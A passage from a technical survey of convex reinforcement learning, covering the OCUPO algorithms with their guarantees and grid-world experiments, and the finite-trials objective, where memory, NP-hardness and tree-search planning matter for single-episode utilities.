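This step requires a separable utility, meaning that each state-action pair's pseudo-reward depends only on the visits to that pair. Otherwise, the agent might have to calculate the whole occupancy measure to find one pseudo-reward. The squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure and the smoothed entropy of state-action visits are both separable. A weaker version of the assumption also allows state entropy, where the pseudo-reward depends on the visits to all the actions in a state. A nonlinear penalty on total cost violates both versions, because every pair's pseudo-reward depends on the cost of the whole episode.

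**Optimistic evaluation.** The agent works backwards from step $H$ to estimate action values. At each step $h$, it fits a linear function $\phi(s,a)^\top v_h$ to the estimated values of the next states it observed. Earlier methods for such processes assumed that the agent could efficiently add up values over the whole state space, and regression on observed next states avoids this. The estimated action value is

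$$\widehat Q_h(s,a)=\widehat r_h(s,a)+\phi(s,a)^\top v_h+\alpha_h\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Gamma_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\widehat r_h$ is the pseudo-reward and $\Gamma_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the pairs seen at step $h$. The agent clips this value to its possible range.

The last term is the exploration bonus. If every pair has its own feature, the bonus equals $\alpha_h/\sqrt{1+n}$ for a pair with $n$ visits, so 99 visits reduce it to a tenth of its initial size. When pairs share features, an unvisited pair gets only a small bonus if the data already cover its features.

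**Natural gradient step.** The new policy multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its estimated value and rescales:

$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{k,h}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\widehat Q_h(s,a)\big).$$

For example, if two actions are equally likely, their values differ by 5 and the step size is $\eta=0.1$, one natural gradient step raises the better action's probability to 62%. The ordinary policy gradient would also multiply the change by the number of visits to the state, so it would barely change the policy in rarely visited states.

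### Reusing old trajectories

The second version, OCUPO-Off, collects only one episode per iteration and keeps all the earlier ones. The agent can still use the old data to estimate $M$, because the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy. But it can't average the old features to find $\omega_h$ for its current policy, because other policies produced them.

Importance weights could correct for this, but they become unreliable when the policies differ greatly. OCUPO-Off instead uses backward feature regression. Let $g_{h,t}(s)$ be the expected feature vector at step $h$ if the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and follows the current policy from there. For $t=h$, the agent can calculate it directly as $\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\phi(s,a)$. For earlier steps,

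$$g_{h,t}(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\;\mathbb E\big[g_{h,t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

This is a Bellman equation with a vector in place of a single value. The calculation runs backwards in time, but it averages over next states, which the stored transitions provide. At each step, the agent regresses $g_{h,t+1}(s')$ on $\phi(s,a)$ over all the stored transitions. When it reaches $t=1$, it averages $g_{h,1}$ over the starting states to get $\omega_h$.

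For example, suppose the agent is estimating the probability that it will be in state 2 of the two-state process at step 3. At step 3, this probability is 0 from state 1 and 1 from state 2. At step 2, it is 0.25 from state 1, because the policy moves with probability 1/4, and still 1 from state 2. At step 1, it is $0.75\times0.25+0.25\times1=0.4375$ from state 1, which matches the direct calculation, $1-0.75^2$. The agent needs only the transition probabilities for this, which it can estimate from any policy's data, as long as the data cover both states.

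With $H=40$, each iteration takes 741 such regressions. Their cost grows with the number of stored episodes but not with the number of states.

A third version, OCUPO-Lin, needs only the features $\phi$. In this setting, called a linear decision process, each next state has its own unknown coefficient vector. The agent estimates these vectors by regression, and the estimate is zero for any state that has never appeared as a next state. After 1,000 episodes of 40 steps, it therefore stores at most 40,000 vectors, however many states there are.

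### Guarantees for OCUPO

The proof starts from the exploitability bound, which bounds each policy's shortfall in utility by its shortfall in return under its own pseudo-reward. Over $K$ iterations, the regret of the natural gradient steps and the sum of the exploration bonuses both grow like $\sqrt K$. For example, if each pair has its own feature, the bonuses for one pair add up to at most $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt K$, which is about $2\sqrt K$. The average shortfall therefore falls as $1/\sqrt K$, and the agent needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations to bring it down to $\varepsilon$.

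OCUPO-On also has to run about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ new episodes per iteration to estimate the average features accurately, for a total of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes. OCUPO-Off runs one episode per iteration and needs only order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in total, the same rate as OCUPO-Lin. None of these bounds requires a starting distribution that covers every state. Lin and colleagues describe the bounds for OCUPO-On and OCUPO-Off as the first such guarantees for bilinear processes with an efficient algorithm, and the bound for OCUPO-Lin as the first of any kind for convex reinforcement learning in linear processes.

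The proof of OCUPO-Off's faster rate has to cover every policy the algorithm might produce, because the policies depend on the same episodes that the algorithm uses to evaluate them. This is possible only if the policies come from a limited class, such as softmax policies whose preferences are linear in some features. The agent therefore projects the policy back onto this class after each natural gradient step. The final policy is within order $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ of the optimum, where $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ is a projection error that more data does not remove.

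All three guarantees apply to an equal mixture of the $K$ policies, not to the last policy alone. Because the utility is concave, the mixture's utility is at least the average utility of the $K$ policies.

The bounds do not contain the number of states, but they are very loose. For an ordinary reward with $H=40$, 104 features of each kind and $\varepsilon=1$, they are about $7\times10^{18}$ episodes for OCUPO-On and $4\times10^{12}$ for OCUPO-Off, before constants and logarithms. A nonlinear utility adds terms with higher powers of the number of features and introduces the smoothness constant $L$, which is $1/\tau$ for entropy with smoothing constant $\tau$. The experiments used $\tau=10^{-8}$, which adds a factor of $L^2=10^{16}$ to the bound for OCUPO-Off. As with PG-OMA, the number of states matters indirectly for entropy.

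### Experiments with OCUPO

Most of the experiments used an 11×11 grid divided into four rooms, with 17 wall cells. Each episode lasted 40 steps and started in one corner. In one task the agent had to maximise state entropy, and in another it had to end up equally often in each of the other three corners. In a third, on an empty 9×9 grid, it had to match a heart-shaped distribution of final positions. The features came from a decomposition of the true transition matrix, so the agent started with a great deal of information about the environment.

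Lin and colleagues first ran both main versions for 1,000 updates. OCUPO-On, with 2,000 episodes per update, improved faster than OCUPO-Off, but it used 2 million episodes in total, while OCUPO-Off used only 1,000. Both learned the desired patterns of visits.

Lin and colleagues then gave every method 50,000 episodes on the entropy and three-corner tasks. OCUPO-On ran with batches of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, while OCUPO-Off updated its policy after every episode. OCUPO-Off had the lowest average regret on both tasks and came close to zero on the three-corner task. They did not retune the settings for each batch size, so some on-policy runs might have done better with other step sizes.

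Another experiment compared OCUPO-Off with 605 policy features, one per state-action pair, and with 104. The larger set did better on entropy and about equally well on the three-corner task. The theorem doesn't cover either set, because it assumes a policy class whose complexity is far smaller than the number of states. With a separate policy for each of the 40 steps, even 104 features give a complexity of 4,160, and there are only 121 states.

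OCUPO-Lin also reduced its average regret on the original grid and on simplified versions with 16 to 64 features. On the entropy task with 64 or 104 features, it made no progress for about the first 200 updates. These runs used a simpler exploration bonus than the one in the theorem.

These experiments give only limited evidence about scaling. An agent can easily count visits to 121 cells, and the experiments don't include a comparison with counting, PG-OMA or the tabular method of Moreno and colleagues. They also provide little evidence about the exploration bonus, because none of them isolates its effect, and the tuned bonus was zero for OCUPO-On on the heart task.

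The table compares the methods, omitting logarithmic factors and the smoothness conditions they share. The paper that introduced the regression method includes no experiments on large state spaces.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Largest environment tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Features given, every state has a starting probability of at least $\rho_{\min}$ | ε-stationary up to an error floor, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | None |
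| PG-OMA | Density family contains the true occupancy measures | ε-stationary, $m\varepsilon^{-4}$ | StarCraft II battle, 3 against 4 units (continuous) |
| PG-OMA | The same, plus concave utility and overparametrised policy | ε-optimal last policy, $m\varepsilon^{-4}$ | The same |
| OCUPO-On | $\phi$ and $\psi$ known, concave separable utility | ε-optimal mixture, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 121 states |
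| OCUPO-Off | The same, plus limited policy class | Mixture within order $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ of the optimum, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 121 states |
| OCUPO-Lin | As OCUPO-Off, but only $\phi$ known | The same as OCUPO-Off | 121 states |

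## When performance is judged on few episodes

The methods described so far maximise the utility of a policy's expected visit frequencies, which are averages over infinitely many episodes. A deployed agent produces only a few episodes, and often just one. A trading strategy, for example, runs in the market only once because the market cannot be reset. Mutti and colleagues argue that performance in such cases should be judged by the utility of the frequencies the agent actually produces, and show that this can change which policy is best.

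### The finite-trials objective

Let $\widehat d_n$ be the share of time that an agent spends in each state, or on each state-action pair, during $n$ episodes of $T$ steps. It is random, and its expectation is $d^\pi$. The finite-trials objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[F(\widehat d_n)\big],$$

while the usual objective is $F(\mathbb E[\widehat d_n])=F(d^\pi)$. If $F$ is linear, the two are equal. Otherwise they generally differ, and Jensen's inequality gives the direction:

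$$\mathbb E[F(\widehat d_n)]\le F(d^\pi)\ \text{ for concave }F,\qquad \mathbb E[f(\widehat d_n)]\ge f(d^\pi)\ \text{ for convex }f.$$

The usual objective is therefore too optimistic. It can overstate a concave utility or understate a convex cost, but never the reverse.

For example, the table compares three policies for the process with one state and two actions, where an episode lasts two steps and the utility is the entropy of the actions.

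| Policy | Entropy of expected frequencies | Average entropy of one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Toss a coin for the first action, then take the other one | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Toss a coin before the episode and repeat that action | 0.693 | 0 |

The usual objective doesn't distinguish between these policies. In a single episode, the first policy takes the same action twice half of the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and otherwise gets $\log 2$, so its average is about 0.347. A biased coin does worse, so this is the highest average that any policy without memory can achieve if it uses the same rule at both steps. The third policy is a mixture policy, like those that several of the earlier algorithms produce, and it gets an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, in every episode.

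The coin-tossing policy does better as the number of episodes grows. The average entropy of its combined frequencies is 0.541 for two episodes, 0.667 for ten and 0.691 for a hundred.

### When memory matters

In this example, a policy could also reach 0.693 by always taking action 1 first and action 2 second, so it needs to know the current step but not the past states or actions. Knowing the step is also enough whenever the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, because a deterministic policy then always produces the same sequence of actions.

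Memory becomes necessary when chance affects the path. Suppose an agent starts in the left or right room with equal probability, passes through a hall, and then chooses a room for its third and last step. If it remembers where it started, it can choose the other room and visit each of the three places once, which gives a state entropy of $\log 3\approx1.099$. Without memory, it returns to its starting room half the time, whatever rule it follows in the hall. Those episodes have an entropy of 0.637, so its average is 0.868.

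As shown earlier, memory makes no difference to the usual objective. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, say this is why earlier work on exploration neglected memory.

### How much the usual objective can cost

Suppose that changing the visit frequencies by a total of 1 changes $F$ by at most $L$, and that there are $S$ states. Mutti and colleagues compare the best policy for $n$ episodes with the best policy for the usual objective. They show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the second falls short of the first on the finite-trials objective by at most

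$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and gives no useful guarantee for small $n$. With $L=1$, $T=10$, $S=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 1,460 for a single episode, although the utilities of any two sets of frequencies differ by at most 2. It falls below 2 only after about 535,000 episodes. Because it is an upper bound, a large value does not show that the loss is large.

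For a concave utility, a shorter argument gives a much better bound. By Jensen's inequality, no policy's finite-trials score exceeds its usual score, and no usual score exceeds the best one. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the usual objective, its loss is therefore at most

$$F(d^{\pi^*})-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[F(\widehat d_n)\big]\ \le\ L\sqrt{S/n}.$$

The last step holds because, at any time step, the expected errors in the frequencies of the $S$ states add up to at most $\sqrt{S/n}$, and averaging over time steps cannot increase this total. With the numbers above, 10,000 episodes are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. A designer can also estimate the left side by simulating $\pi^*$, without finding the best finite-trials policy. For the coin-tossing policy, the left side is $0.693-0.347\approx0.347$, which equals the loss. This estimate also works for entropy without smoothing,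 which has no finite $L$.

### Histories as states

The finite-trials problem for one episode becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if each state is the full history of the episode so far. The reward is 0 until the episode ends and then equals $F$ of the frequencies in the completed history. The expected return is therefore $\mathbb E[F(\widehat d_1)]$, and the Bellman equation applies again. As with any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, though it may need memory.

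The drawback is the number of histories. With three states and two actions, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, sequences of ten state-action pairs. If the utility depends only on visit counts, the agent needs to remember only those counts and its current state. Ten visits can be divided among three states in only 66 ways, but 100 visits can be divided among 100 states in about $4.5\times10^{58}$ ways, so this doesn't help much in large environments.

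An agent without memory sees only the last entry of the history, so it faces a partially observable decision process, in which different situations look the same. In the hall, for example, it can't tell which room it came from. Mutti and colleagues argue that the best policy without memory must randomise wherever the best action depends on the history. This can be true if the policy has to use the same rule at every step, as the coin-tossing example shows. If the rule can depend on the step, some deterministic policy is always among the best. The agent uses the rule for a given state and step at most once per episode, so the average score is linear in that rule's action probabilities. In the hall, every rule does equally well, including always going left.

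Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as many problems with no known efficient algorithm. Mutti and colleagues prove this for entropy from 3SAT, a standard logic problem, by way of partially observable processes. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a simpler proof for discounted problems, based on the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. In the corresponding decision process, the agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include it. The cost is the squared difference between the total and the target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, including 3 and 8 gives a cost of 0. An algorithm that could always tell whether a cost of 0 is possible would solve every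 subset sum problem, so the single-episode problem is hard even when the cost is smooth and convex, as it is here.

### Several episodes

*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to more than one episode. If the agent runs its episodes one after another and remembers the earlier ones, the episodes amount to one long episode. If several copies of the agent run in parallel and share all their observations, they amount to one agent with a much larger state and action space. In both cases, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal.

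Copies of an agent may need to randomise if they cannot communicate. Suppose two copies each take a single action, and the utility is the entropy of the empirical distribution of their two actions. A deterministic policy makes both copies take the same action, so the entropy is 0. If each copy instead chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, their actions differ half of the time and the average entropy is 0.347 nats.

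### Learning in an unknown environment

Mutti and colleagues also ask how much experience an agent needs to learn a good single-episode policy. They measure regret, which here is the total shortfall in utility over $K$ learning episodes compared with the best policy. They adapt an algorithm by Chatterji and colleagues for problems in which feedback arrives only at the end of each episode. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

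$$d_w^{7/2}B^{3/2}T^2S\sqrt{AK},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt K$.

The result relies on two strong assumptions. One is that the utility is a weighted sum of $d_w$ known features of the history, with a weight vector of length at most $B$. The features can be nonlinear, so the utility need not be linear in the visit frequencies. If the agent knows the utility, $d_w=B=1$ and the bound becomes $T^2S\sqrt{AK}$. This is $T^{3/2}\sqrt S$ times the best possible rate for ordinary rewards, or about 316 times for $T=10$ and $S=100$, ignoring constants.

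The other assumption is a planning oracle, a procedure that returns the best single-episode policy for any environment. Finding that policy is the NP-hard problem described above. The bound therefore shows that a moderate amount of data is enough, but not that an agent can process it in a reasonable time.

### Experiments in small environments

In three small environments, Mutti and colleagues compared the best single-episode policy with the best policy for the usual objective. They computed the single-episode policy by solving the extended process and ran both policies 1,000 times.

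- **Exploration.** The agent had six steps to spread its visits over three states. The single-episode policy visited all states equally often in every run and so always achieved the maximum entropy. The usual policy chose randomly in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.
- **Risk aversion.** Over five steps, the agent chose between a safe state with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 10, and it could end up in a third state with no reward. The objective was the conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-episode policy adjusted to what had already happened and did significantly better.
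- **Imitation.** Over 12 steps, the agent tried to match an expert who spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-episode policy matched these shares exactly in every run, while the usual policy sometimes missed them.

The risk experiment is hard to interpret because a single episode has only one return, and the printed formula does not specify which outcomes the worst 40% is drawn from. In all three experiments, the two policies differed both in their objective and in whether they had memory, so the results do not separate the effects of these two differences.

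The experiments in the paper on entropy isolate the effect of memory better, because both policies maximised the same single-episode entropy. Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy with memory to the best one that used a single fixed rule for each state, over 100 runs. In a three-state environment with nine-step episodes, the policy with memory always produced an optimal path, while the other often did not. In River Swim, where the last of three states is hard to reach, both policies were equally good at reaching it in ten steps, but only the one with memory then balanced its visits to the other two.

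### When the usual objective is adequate

For a linear utility, the number of episodes doesn't change the average score, even with a linear constraint, as long as the limit applies to the expected cost. But a policy that meets this limit on average can still exceed it in individual episodes. In the earlier two-state example, the best policy averages exactly 2.5 discounted visits to state 2, which is the limit. It exceeds 2.5 in the 58% of episodes where the agent moves there within its first three steps.

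The usual objective is also suitable if the agent will run for many episodes and only the combined frequencies matter, as when it collects a large dataset. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show how slowly the difference can disappear. For a cost that curves upward by at least $c>0$ in every direction, a fixed policy's average cost over $n$ episodes exceeds the usual cost by at least

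$$\frac{c}{2n}\sum_{s,a}\operatorname{Var}\big[\widehat d_1(s,a)\big].$$

The excess therefore shrinks no faster than $1/n$, unless the frequencies are the same in every episode.

One very long episode can replace many short ones if the utility depends on long-run averages. In the coin-tossing example, a single episode of 200 steps gives the same average entropy, 0.691, as 100 episodes of two steps. Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between the objectives fades in infinitely long episodes. Santos and colleagues showed that it does for long-run averages if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, because the frequencies in almost every run then converge to the same values.

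Longer episodes don't solve the problem in two important cases. In the first, an agent's first action takes it permanently to one of two states, so each episode contains only one of them, however long it lasts. The second is discounting, which gives the first steps a large weight even in an infinite episode. Suppose the utility is $-\lVert d-(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\rVert^2$ and the agent chooses between two states by a fair coin toss at every step. The usual score, which is the utility of the expected distribution, is 0, but the average score of one infinite discounted episode is $-0.026$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $-0.0025$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

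In their experiments, Santos and colleagues added a small chance of jumping to any state, so that no run could get stuck. The difference vanished for long-run averages but remained under discounting. The theorem also covers only policies that use the same rule throughout. A mixture policy uses one of its components for the whole episode, so a longer episode does not make its frequencies match the mixture's average. The single policy recovered from the average occupancy measure avoids this problem.

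### Planning and compact memory

When the usual objective is not adequate, an agent can plan during the episode instead of computing an action for every possible history. Santos and colleagues developed a method that does this for discounted problems. The agent stores its current state and a running table of its discounted visits. Before each action, it runs Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the most promising ones. As the number of simulations grows, the choice converges to the best action. Stopping after $H$ steps adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$, which is negligible for $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=200$.

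Each test was run 10 times, with 4,000 search iterations before every action. The table shows average costs for a single episode, where lower is better. In Taxi, the agent picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid.

| Task | Random policy | Best policy for the usual objective | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, Frozen Lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
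| Exploration, hill-climbing car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, Frozen Lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, hill-climbing car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In the exploration tasks, the usual policy was only slightly better than acting at random, and tree search improved on the usual policy by a larger margin. But tree search takes 800,000 iterations for a 200-step episode and requires a simulator of the environment. The table of visits also becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

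An agent can save memory by keeping only part of its history. Mutti and colleagues suggest remembering the last few steps, keeping visit counts that fade over time, or using a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the history. A window of two steps is enough for the best result in their three-state environment, but in River Swim any window shorter than the episode performs worse than the full history.

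Some objectives need very little memory. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) trains an agent to match the distribution of an expert's returns across episodes, using policies that depend only on the current state, the step and the reward collected so far. The same idea works for any utility that depends on a few running totals. For example, if the utility is an episode's total reward minus a nonlinear penalty on its total cost, the agent needs to remember only the reward and cost so far.

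If no such summary is obvious, the agent can learn one. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the rule for updating the agent's memory and the rule for choosing actions together to maximise the return. The paper proves a policy gradient theorem and convergence guarantees. On several tasks with history-dependent rewards, its method outperformed others that train the memory to make predictions. A single-episode utility is also a history-dependent reward, given at the end of the episode, so the method could in principle apply to convex reinforcement learning. But the problem is NP-hard, so it is unlikely that any method can find the best policy efficiently in every environment.
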